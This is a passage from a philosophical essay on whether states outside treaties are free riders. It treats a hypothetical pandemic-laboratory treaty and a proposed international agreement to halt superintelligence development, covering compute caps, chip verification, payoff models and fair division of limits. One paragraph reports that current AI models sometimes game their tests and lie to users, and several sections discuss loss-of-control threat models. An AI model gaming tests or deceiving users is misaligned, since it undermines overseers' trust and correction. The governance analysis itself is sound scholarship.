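On Lefkowitz's account, a government accepts a benefit it can't avoid only if it would rather have the benefit and pay its share than have neither. Praise for the forest shows that a government values it, but not that the value exceeds its share of $3.6 billion. The empty fund is equally hard to interpret, because some governments may have thought the price too high and some may have hoped that others would pay. People also worried about what would happen to deposits if the fund missed its target, which would have been a sensible reason to wait. Only the governments that thought the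 forest worth their share and left the cost to others look like free riders.

### Sincere disbelief

Suppose the tenth state's ministers honestly believe that closing the laboratories achieves nothing. Lefkowitz thinks they have no fair-play duty, even if everyone else finds their judgment nearly inexplicable. They aren't exploiting the other states, because they would be willing to see the treaty collapse. He makes an exception when failing to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights. A state would then have a natural duty to contribute, whether or not it received the benefit. A laboratory that could kill millions of foreigners could plausibly fall under this exception, although a 2 per cent risk is not a certain violation.

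Armstrong argues that sincere disbelief does not remove a state's duty when the good is necessary and gets used up. Like Arneson, he separates duty from blame, so a state can be an innocent free rider. Forests, for example, can absorb only so much carbon dioxide, and each country's emissions increase the amount of forest that somebody has to protect. If sincere disbelief removed the duty, the countries protecting forests would have to take on extra burdens whenever another country made a mistake. For goods that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others, Armstrong leaves open whether innocent ignorance weakens or removes the duty.

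Safety from pandemics can be used up if governments are willing to tolerate some risk. Suppose all ten states would tolerate a yearly risk of 4 per cent. Two laboratories could then stay open, with a combined risk of 3.96 per cent. If the tenth state keeps one because it sees no danger, the other nine can have only one between them. Its mistake burdens them much as emissions burden forest countries, so Armstrong's reasoning would apply. If the aim is to have no laboratories, there is no allowance to use up, and the complaint is only that the tenth state endangers people.

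### Joining and leaving

The tenth state might ratify the laboratory treaty, wait three years while the other nine close their laboratories, and withdraw shortly before it has to close its own. Ratification by a representative government is about the best evidence of acceptance available. The state would also have had three years of reduced risk because the others gave up their laboratories. On Lefkowitz's account, it seems to owe them something for those years even if the treaty allowed it to leave.

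The state's future duty is less clear. If it withdrew because new ministers sincerely think the treaty is a bad bargain, it no longer accepts the benefits and the duty stops growing. If they still think the treaty is worth its burdens and merely prefer to let others carry them, the duty continues.

Follesdal doubts that fair play explains treaty obligations, because a treaty binds a state before it has received anything from the other parties. He relies instead on a principle of non-manipulation, which forbids a state from frustrating expectations it has deliberately created in others. This principle explains why a state is bound the day after it ratifies, and why members have a grievance if they closed their laboratories because they expected the tenth state to follow.

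But a state that joins a treaty with a withdrawal clause has led the others to expect only that it will comply until it gives proper notice and leaves. If it does so, it hasn't clearly deceived anybody. A lawful withdrawal can still violate fair play if the government timed it to collect the benefits and avoid the burdens. Follesdal's principle explains better than fair play why it is wrong for a state to ratify and then cheat before any other state has done anything for it.

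### A concealed view

On Lefkowitz's account, a government that privately thinks the laboratory treaty is well worth joining has accepted the benefit even if it publicly calls the treaty useless, because what matters is what its officials believe. The lie only makes the duty hard to prove. Lefkowitz says a deeply unreasonable public assessment gives others grounds to suspect a lie. He recognises that this raises the question of who should have the burden of proof, especially when the answer might justify coercion, but he doesn't settle it.

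A false refusal is tempting because the refuser loses so little. Klosko points out in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that people receive public goods whether or not they accept them, so refusing one has different implications from refusing an excludable good. A person who turns down a library card loses the use of the books, but a state that renounces the benefits of a pandemic treaty stays just as safe.

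Renzo (2013) proposes a rule for citizens that could be adapted to states. He thinks that rejecting a benefit frees a person from the duty of fair play only if she would still reject it without biased beliefs caused by a wish to free-ride. This condition covers self-deception as well as lying. He argues that, because self-deception is common, people who reject the state's benefits must give adequate reasons for doing so. If they don't, others may treat them as though they had the duty, even though they might not have it.

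Governments are better equipped than most citizens to meet such a demand, since they have scientific advisers and can publish their assessments. But they can also commission assessments that support the conclusion they want. And if the treaty's members decide which reasons are adequate, they will be judging a case they have an interest in. Renzo's rule would also only permit the members to treat a silent or evasive government as bound, which doesn't show that the government has a duty.

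### Evidence of acceptance

International lawyers have long faced a similar problem with custom, since they must determine whether states follow a practice from a sense of legal obligation. Lefkowitz notes that some scholars would drop this requirement because governments' motives are so obscure, but he thinks that without it nobody could explain why custom binds. Lawyers' methods of inferring belief from conduct could also help identify acceptance, but the beliefs in question are different. Whether a government regards a rule as law doesn't settle whether it thinks the rule is a good bargain.

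Silence is particularly weak evidence, although it can help to establish a custom. A government that says nothing about a laboratory treaty may have no opinion about whether the benefits justify the burdens. Lefkowitz also observes that a state's ability to object depends partly on the size and sophistication of its diplomatic corps, so a poor state's silence is even weaker evidence.

A state's protests when members breach the agreement are somewhat better evidence, but a state that values the other closures might still value them less than what it would give up by closing its own laboratory.

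A state reveals more when it offers to join on certain terms. If the tenth state offers to close its laboratory in return for five more years and help for its scientists, it has indicated that it would prefer the treaty on those terms to no treaty. It has not accepted the members' terms, and it may be exaggerating its burden to get a better deal. But once the members meet its stated terms, it can't easily go on claiming that the closures are worthless.

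Internal documents would often be the best evidence. A cost-benefit study that the health ministry wrote before the treaty became controversial is more credible than a speech the foreign minister gave afterwards. But the defence ministry may have reached the opposite conclusion, and Lefkowitz's conditions include no rule for combining the beliefs of officials who disagree. The most natural rule would be to look for a decision by whoever has the authority to make foreign policy. That rule makes acceptance easier to identify, but it also lets a government avoid accepting anything by never making a decision.

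The members could also threaten to reopen their laboratories unless the tenth state closed its own. If it gave way, they would have good evidence that it had always thought the treaty worth the burden of complying. But if it refused, they could not tell whether the government was sincere or simply doubted that they would act. To find out, they would have to reopen the laboratories and bring back the danger that the treaty was meant to remove.

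## Whether a state outside an AI agreement is a free rider

Many people who want an agreement on artificial intelligence fear that somebody will build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost every mental task, and that nobody will be able to control it. A single failure might be final, so the agreement's members could hardly test an outsider's sincerity by resuming the dangerous work themselves. This risk makes a state's refusal to join more serious, but it also makes "free rider" a doubtful description of that state, because a free rider enjoys a benefit that others provide, and the refusal may leave no benefit to enjoy.

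### What the members would give up

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, first published it in November 2025 and has since revised it. Under its fifteen draft articles, states would halt progress towards superintelligence until they could continue safely, possibly decades later. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

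The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

The central limit is on training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ on the spot, and smaller runs would need no oversight. The ban would cover a run as large as the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

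A limit on computing would not stay effective by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is too few for anyone to be monitoring. Members would therefore also ban the design of more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduces the computing needed to train them. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

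Verification would depend mainly on the chips. Members would move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia) into declared facilities under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Research is harder to check, and members would rely on interviews with scientists, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points.

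Members could keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this reasonably safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much to create a superintelligence by themselves. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so allowing this would now be riskier.

Article I imposes duties only on members. They must not build superintelligence or let anyone within their jurisdiction work towards it. They must also assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures to prevent such work in outside states. MIRI's *Summary* says that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. But only members could own AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence, and later articles allow for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

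The article is therefore consistent with the consent rule, at least on paper, because it contains no claim that outsiders have any obligation, including one to repay the members for their restraint. Its stated reason for denying outsiders the chips is the safety of the members and of all life on Earth. A nearly identical *Article I* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a note to it compares a non-signatory's creation of one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat. The drafters' objection is about danger, so anyone who wants to call the outsiders free riders has to supply a separate argument.

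### Research, emergency plans and restraint

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) define the good broadly, to include the safety of AI systems, scientific knowledge about their risks, and institutions for governing them. They expect free riding by governments and companies to leave all of these underfunded.

Free riding on research is fairly harmless, because a country that has paid for none of the work can use a published method for testing models without leaving less for anyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that rivals can gain by sharing some research that gives neither much of a competitive edge, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some methods make a system both safer and more capable, so governments may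 keep them secret, and they would then no longer be public goods.

Emergency planning is similar. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that preparations for when prevention fails are systematically underfunded because a few bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely. A country that never pays for such preparations but would welcome them in a crisis is a free rider in the ordinary sense.

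A country that refuses to restrain its AI development may undo the restraint of all the others, whereas one that contributes no research only leaves the world with somewhat less of it. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that the great powers form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a good to supply it whatever others do. This could be true of testing methods or technical standards, but not entirely of restraint, because restraint by the United States and China cannot replace that of a third country that keeps building.

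### Ten states and two sets of payoffs

How much a holdout can gain depends on how restraint produces safety. Suppose ten states could each build dangerous AI systems, and each state that holds back loses 6 units of benefit in income, medicine and military power.

In one version, each state's restraint reduces the danger a little, which is worth 1 to every state. If all ten restrain, each gains 10 and gives up 6, for a net payoff of 4. If one holds out, it gains 9 and gives up nothing, while the others get 9 − 6 = 3. The holdout has raised its own payoff by 5 and lowered everyone else's by 1. The agreement can survive up to three holdouts, because the seven remaining members still get 1 each, compared with zero if nobody restrained. A fourth holdout would eliminate their gain.

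In the other version, each state gains 10 if all of them show restraint, and nothing if even one defects. Universal restraint again leaves each state with a net gain of 4. But if one state holds out, the other nine each lose 6, and the holdout loses the good as well. It gets only g, its private gain from the systems it builds.

| | Each state's restraint is worth 1 to all | One defection destroys a good worth 10 |
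|---|---|---|
| All ten restrain | 4 each | 4 each |
| One holds out | Holdout 9, others 3 | Holdout g, others −6 |

In the additive version, every state has a reason to hold out, even if all agree about the danger. In the all-or-nothing version, a state that accepts these figures and trusts the others will hold out only if g is more than 4. A refusal in that version suggests that the state expects an unusually large prize, disputes the figures or doubts that the others will keep their word. The fair-play complaint fits the additive version well, since the holdout does better than anyone else and owes that entirely to the other states' sacrifices. In the all-or-nothing version, the holdout has almost nothing to free-ride on, which is why Klosko excluded goods of this kind.

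The members' restraint may still increase g. Suppose that building the systems would be worth 2 to a state in a ten-way race, but 8 if the other nine had stopped. The holdout then gains 6 of its 8 from the others' restraint, even though the good they were trying to produce no longer exists. The holdout is like a cyclist who sprints away while the other riders have stopped to help someone who has crashed. He is taking advantage of them, but fair play describes the wrong poorly. It would require him to bear his share of the burden in return for the benefit, but he loses his lead if he stops too. Simmons's version requires that the benefit be taken together with its burden, which is impossible here.

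AI probably has features of both versions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose whether to pause or to advance in secret. Each government does best by advancing while its rival pauses, next best in a joint pause, worse in a race, and worst by pausing while its rival advances. This ranking makes the game a Prisoners' Dilemma, like the additive version. But a late breakout in the model cannot be reversed or punished, which is closer to the all-or-nothing version. A government that has lost control of a superintelligence cannot make amends the way a fare dodger can by paying the next day.

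### A state that builds dangerous systems

The main complaint against a state that keeps working towards superintelligence is that it endangers everyone else, whether or not they have restrained themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a public cost because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. Scher similarly contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its opponents, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its owner too. A government that builds superintelligence probably doesn't believe this, since it would have little reason to build it if it did.

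Not everything above the draft's limits is dangerous, however. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake well before the edge. That leaves a margin in which a state could exceed the limit without doing much harm. An outside state that trained a medical and legal assistant with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, using the methods of 2025, would have something comparable to DeepSeek-V3, which has not caused a catastrophe. The members have given up the freedom to do this, and they would object mainly that it is unfair for an outsider to keep it. If many states used the same freedom, the margin would disappear, as in the additive example.

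The draft avoids this distinction by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Members might sensibly accept this presumption among themselves, since it spares them arguments about intent. But applying it to an outsider that never accepted it means treating an unfair act as dangerous before anyone has shown the danger. The members would need to show that the particular system, or the programme it belongs to, creates a serious risk.

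### A state that hosts other people's projects

A country might build nothing itself but let foreign companies do work on its territory that they are forbidden to do at home. The draft forbids members to host, fund or supply prohibited research. Scher and colleagues had in mind cases such as a company in one country hiring an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. If the third country is outside the agreement, the ban on hosting does not apply to it. It would have trouble getting chips, since members would normally refuse to sell them, but it might already have some or buy smuggled ones.

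The host state's business depends on the member states' restraint. An inn just over the border from a county that bans alcohol sells more of it because of the ban. Similarly, a country that sells electricity and legal protection to AI companies can charge more once other countries have turned those companies away.

In an extended version of the additive example, nine states have joined and the tenth hosts projects that the members have banned at home. Each project that moves there cancels the benefit of one member's restraint. After d projects have moved, each member gets 3 − d, and the host gets 9 − d plus its fees. Three moves leave the members no better off than they would be with no agreement, while the host still gets 6 plus its fees. The host is more plainly a free rider than the builder is, because it benefits from the common safety that remains and also sells exemptions from the rules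 that produce it.

If one of the hosted projects comes close to superintelligence, the objection to the danger matters much more. The host will say that a foreign company is doing the building, but the strength of that excuse depends on what the host knows and could easily find out. A landlord who rents a barn to a farmer has a better excuse than one who rents it to strangers who pay triple and ask him never to look inside. Ignorance is a weaker answer to the charge of unfairness, because the host knows it is collecting fees for activities other states have given up.

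### A state that neither builds nor hosts

Most countries have no project near the frontier and could simply decline to sign. In the additive example, suppose that such a country would give up nothing by holding back, and add nothing to the others' safety, because it was never going to build anything. It gets 9 while the members get 3, and these figures would be the same if it signed. No other country gains as much while giving up as little, yet it is hard to say what this one has failed to contribute.

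An idle state that signed the draft agreement would owe no money to the regular budget, which the members of the Executive Council fund. It would have to declare any large chip clusters, admit inspectors, police its own researchers and give up the option of building later. If it stayed out, it would lose the right to buy AI chips but could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. It could therefore use present-day AI and benefit from the safety that others provide while avoiding inspections, which is free riding on a modest scale.

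Even an idle state outside the agreement burdens the members, who have to monitor it. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that news of a secret project arrives at a constant average rate of m findings a month, and that rivals can respond only if it arrives within w months, so the chance of finding out in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In an invented example where rivals must find out within six months, the chance is about 95 per cent if inspections and whistleblowers produce 0.5 findings a month, but about 45 per cent if the rate without inspectors is 0.1. An idle state could easily remove most of this uncertainty by letting inspectors in, so the members have some reason to resent its refusal.

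It is less clear that the members have given such a country a benefit at all. If a man stops driving drunk through a village, the villagers are safer, but they owe him nothing, because he had no right to endanger them. Likewise, if American and Chinese companies are creating a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, Kenya and Uruguay do not owe the two governments anything for stopping them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of collective responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers, and describing idle countries as free riders could easily have that effect.

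But the members would do more than stop endangering people. They would also pay for inspections, track chips, restrain third countries and give up training runs within the safety margin, which they may have been fully entitled to carry out. An idle country benefits from this extra effort, and fair play could require it to give something in return. That return would be small, perhaps openness about its own chips and researchers, and far less than the 6 that a state with an AI industry loses through restraint. A state that is building dangerous systems can't use the drunk driver's example in its defence, because it is still endangering people.

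A state can also do its share without joining the agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. This would matter a great deal because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. If Taiwan accepted the inspections and the limits, nobody could reasonably accuse it of free riding.

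### Governments that deny the benefit

All this assumes that restraint makes people safer. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that the danger is serious and think that limits would damage the United States. They cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and argue that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or move ahead. Chatham House reports that opponents of a slowdown often point to the strategic advantage of winning the race.

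Some of these objections do not deny the benefit. McBride and Thierer predict that authoritarian states will cheat and that the agreement therefore won't produce real restraint. A government that refuses only for this reason might value a joint pause highly and join if it could check what others were doing. Roussel and colleagues call such a situation a world of Trust, in which both states prefer a mutual pause to a race but each fears being the only one to stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a unilateral moratorium because it would help China. That objection does not apply to a moratorium that China also observes.

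The payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* give a more exact way to tell these governments apart. A free rider likes racing alone (T) best, then a joint pause (C), then an open race (R). A distrustful government prefers a joint pause even to racing alone, and needs only assurance that its rival will pause. A dissenter prefers an open race to a joint pause. The model leaves out sincere dissenters because it assumes that both governments prefer C to R.

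A dissenter may still benefit from other people's restraint. McBride and Thierer's own argument implies that a country gains a competitive advantage when its rival accepts limits. A government that agreed with them and stayed out would presumably be pleased to see China stop, because it would face less competition, but it would not consider itself any safer. Like the cyclist's benefit, this is a poor basis for a duty of fair play.

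The evidence on the danger itself is largely expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Median estimates for extinction are often around 5 per cent. Scher and colleagues also note that current models sometimes game their tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. This behaviour is good evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but weaker evidence about how likely a far more capable system would be to kill everyone.

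Governments' views seem to be shifting, though not all in the same direction. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, July 2026) reported that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, while India and many countries in the Global South were more concerned with who gets access to the leading models. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising but that there is still little strategic room for a moratorium. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A government could therefore deny that it benefits from an agreement even though most of its citizens would recognise the benefit, but the poll did not ask whether respondents would pay for a treaty.

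However, nobody has observed a superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues admit that the surveys involve great uncertainty about the underlying models. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, and any reassurance they took from AI's limited abilities at that time is now much weaker. Their worry about losing a strategic lead still applies.

Small differences in the estimated risk can change a government's best choice completely. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for a state that races. In a much simplified version of their model, a state that races alone is sure to get there first, which is worth 1 if all goes well. With probability r it loses control instead, which costs it L. If both states pause, suppose each gets ½. Racing is then the better choice when

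(1 − r) − rL > ½, or L < (½ − r)/r.

At a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. At a 1 per cent risk, the limit rises to 49 times. Two governments that care equally about their citizens' survival could therefore disagree about whether a pause is worthwhile because they estimate the risk differently.

A leading state may also overestimate what it would lose by joining. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race could still do better inside a treaty, given plausible values for victory and catastrophe. It would do better outside if its chance of winning were high enough and the risk of catastrophe low enough.

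Simmons would excuse a government that sincerely sees no benefit, but Klosko would let the members try to prove that it does benefit. They could probably show that everyone needs protection from a 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction, if the chance is really that high. They would also have to show that this agreement reduces it. A government could accept the surveys and still doubt that limits on arithmetic operations would stop anyone for long, given how quickly the computing needed has been falling. This doubt seems harder to dismiss as self-serving than doubt about the risk, since the drafters themselves say that advances in AI could make their proposal less effective.

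### Delay that does not last

MIRI says its agreement would give the world "breathing room", a more modest aim than permanent safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Suppose an American company would build a superintelligence in three years, and a company in a third country would build one in five. If the United States and China agree to stop but the third country does not, its company finishes in year five. The agreement has failed, but everyone has had two more years without superintelligence, including the people of the third country.

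If the danger was real, those years were a benefit. Neighbours who hold back a river with sandbags for a week give a family downstream a dry week, even if the river then breaks through. If the family uses that week to carry its furniture upstairs, some of the benefit outlasts the sandbags. Safety research would be the equivalent for AI. If two years of work reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent, that improvement would remain after the agreement collapsed, provided the company that finished first used the results.

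That last condition is a serious weakness. A partial halt stops only the states that agree to it, so the first superintelligence then comes from a state that refused, whose developers may well be less careful. If they faced a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe where the Americans would have faced 10, the halt would have delayed superintelligence by two years but made catastrophe more likely. The delay would also have postponed any cures and economic growth that a safe superintelligence might have brought, and people who died in the meantime would have missed them. So the value of even a temporary delay depends on the disputed risk and on who would have been first.

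If the delay was worth having, the third country benefited from the other countries' sacrifice and contributed nothing, so they can fairly call it a free rider for those two years. It also endangered everyone by ending the delay, which is a separate and much more serious complaint. The members would have to make both complaints during the delay, using whatever evidence about the risk they had then, because afterwards everyone might be dead, or the superintelligence might have turned out to be safe, in which case the third country would say that the members had sacrificed two years for nothing.

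## Whether the terms are fair enough to bind those who did not write them

Even if the third country gained from the delay, its government could reply that the members had offered it a bad deal. This is a serious objection to a fair-play argument, because what anyone owes a scheme depends on how fairly it divides its burdens. An AI restraint agreement would hold states in very different positions to the same limit, and most of them would have had no part in setting it.

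### Dividing a limit between three states

Suppose three states train AI systems. The leader uses 900 units of computing a year. The latecomer, whose industry is young but growing fast, uses 90. The renter, a middle-income country with hardly any chips, uses 10 units rented from data centres abroad. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls countries that depend on rented chips in this way the "Compute South".

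Inspectors then conclude that the three can safely use only 300 units a year between them, so they must give up 700. They could divide the 300 in several ways:

| Rule | Leader | Latecomer | Renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the agreement | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Equal limits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Limits in proportion to existing capacity | 270 | 27 | 3 |
| Cuts by capacity to bear the cost | 200 | 90 | 10 |
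| Cuts by past contribution to the danger | 235 | 55 | 10 |

Equal limits require the leader to give up eight-ninths of its computing. The renter gets an allowance ten times what it uses, but can't do much with it unless it acquires chips or is allowed to sell what it doesn't need. The latecomer loses nothing on the day it signs, but if its industry doubles every year, it will reach the limit in about two months.

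"Capacity" can mean two nearly opposite things. If it means the capacity a state has already built, every state loses 70 per cent of what it has, and the leader keeps ten times the latecomer's allowance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked roughly like this. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept, came to resent the ratio, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. If capacity means the ability to bear a loss, the leader makes the whole cut, because it is by far the richest of the three.

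The last row divides the 700 according to who created the danger, assuming that the leader did 95 per cent of that work and the latecomer 5 per cent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the UN climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as a model for AI. Under that principle, every state shares the task, but states do more if they did more to cause the problem or are better able to solve it.

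Countries that industrialised early can argue that nobody knew about global warming for most of the time they were emitting. AI developers have less of an excuse. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Past contributions to the risk are hard to measure, though. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A tally of training runs would not count the transformer as a contribution by the country whose researchers published it.

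The comparison with climate change has a more important limit. A superintelligence built in a poor country would be as dangerous as one built in California, so the allowance for superintelligence has to be zero for everybody. States can bargain only over the safety margin below superintelligence, the costs of inspection, and access to the systems that remain legal.

### An equal cap that preserves a lead

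Suppose the leader's best model took 10²⁷ operations to train. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the leader keep running it, while the latecomer could not train any model above the common cap of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth as much.

Without an agreement, this gap would close by itself. If the computing needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, the latecomer could use 10²⁴ operations to match the leader's model after a little over six years. But the ban on research would stop that decline, so the leader's advantage would last as long as the agreement, which might be decades, even though every member had obeyed the same rule.

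Some of the gap is less serious than it looks, because the latecomer could keep using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. Training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train them afresh under the cap. The latecomer couldn't download the leader's closed models, and its engineers would have little chance to learn how to build anything comparable.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and the leader does give up the chance to move further ahead. Whether the freeze hurts the latecomer depends on what would have happened without it. If the latecomer's computing quadrupled each year while the leader's doubled, it would go from a tenth of the leader's level to parity in a little over three years, and the freeze would prevent that. If the growth rates were reversed, the freeze would keep the latecomer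 from falling further behind. Each government will presumably believe whichever forecast supports its position on the agreement.

The complaint gets stronger if the leader chooses when to freeze. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that American policymakers want to extend their lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating. Some estimates put the current lead at six to twelve months. Closing loopholes in export controls would help extend it, and might persuade China to settle before the terms got worse. Mahmood also points out that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set identical limits for two powers that were already roughly equal. An identical limit is harder to defend as fair when the powers are unequal, particularly if one has spent the previous two years weakening the other.

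### The complaint from states with less AI capacity

Most governments have only recently begun to discuss AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that 128 delegations discussed it in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Assembly's president concluded that AI governance must address developing countries' needs and prevent a new divide.

Developing countries had set out their case in Geneva that July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance. In *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation, speaking for more than 130 developing countries, predicted that the next divide would be over the capacity to develop AI, govern it and adapt it to national needs. The group asked for finance, technology transfer and room to set its own policies. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run jointly, argued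 more bluntly in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion, and that technology transfer should be mandatory.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds a reason to expect the gap to persist. Investment in AI gives the leading countries more influence over technical standards and rules, which in turn strengthens their economic position. An agreement that froze the technical gap would probably preserve much of the political gap too.

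These governments were talking about development, and none of them claimed a right to build a superintelligence. Their complaint applies to the agreement's other terms, which ban research into more capable general-purpose models and require inspection of any sizeable group of chips. Even there the complaint has limits, because a country that wants a model in its own languages could still train a useful one under the cap if inspectors approved.

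The renter may also be giving up less than its diplomats suggest. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt leaves many governments little money for costly AI industries, but that they can adopt existing technology. Such a country gives up very little by promising never to build a frontier model, whereas the latecomer loses an industry it could have had. The renter has more reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers for technology its hospitals and schools will need.

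### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for trading restraint for access. Five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other parties renounced such weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties that can help them develop it agree to do so.

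The bargain attracted nearly every country, although it was plainly unequal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts it with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Critics say the nuclear regime deepened global inequality, and the paper warns that a club of advanced states could do the same in AI.

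Many governments now claim a right of access to technology in general for peaceful use. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) recognises an "inalienable right" of all states to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It expresses concern about undue export restrictions, especially on developing countries, but adds that nobody should abuse the right to spread weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, many states have read the series of resolutions to which it belongs as a critique of export controls.

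The resolution's text doesn't mention AI, but when the Assembly adopted it for a fourth time in late 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman for China, which sponsored it, linked it to AI and the widening gap between rich and poor countries (Yicai, *中国提交的决议再获高票通过*, 2026). China's position would become awkward if it helped lead an AI agreement, since it would then be denying chips to every state outside the agreement.

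The AI agreement differs from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in several ways, and not all of them count against it. It is fairer in that it would forbid superintelligence to every state, including the leader, whereas the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else.

Peaceful uses of AI are harder to separate from dangerous ones than peaceful uses of nuclear technology are. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model, however, might both help a doctor and design a better training method. Members would therefore have to withhold or closely supervise some of the systems that joiners most want for peaceful purposes, whereas a country that accepted the nuclear bargain could at least run its own power station.

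The agreements also differ in how they are supposed to end. The parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, and the five nuclear powers still have their weapons. The halt on AI is supposed to be temporary, but if every state resumed where it had stopped, the leader would still have its old advantage. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions might be an AI project under global monitoring. A guaranteed share in that project's results would answer the latecomer's complaint much better than a discount on today's models.

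### Inducements and fair terms

MIRI proposes to attract reluctant states by letting members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs, and the founding members would do most of the early monitoring, which is expensive relative to small countries' economies. States that stayed out would lose access to supervised chips and could face bans on the AI services they export. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes participants from outsiders by their access to the most advanced chips.

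A state can have a good reason to join an agreement without getting a fair deal. Suppose a latecomer would get a payoff of 4 inside the agreement and 5 outside it. The members can get it to sign by raising its payoff inside to 6 or by lowering its payoff outside to 3. Only the higher payoff inside improves the latecomer's terms. If the members lower the payoff outside instead, the latecomer's signature is evidence that it preferred 4 to 3, but not that 4 was a fair share.

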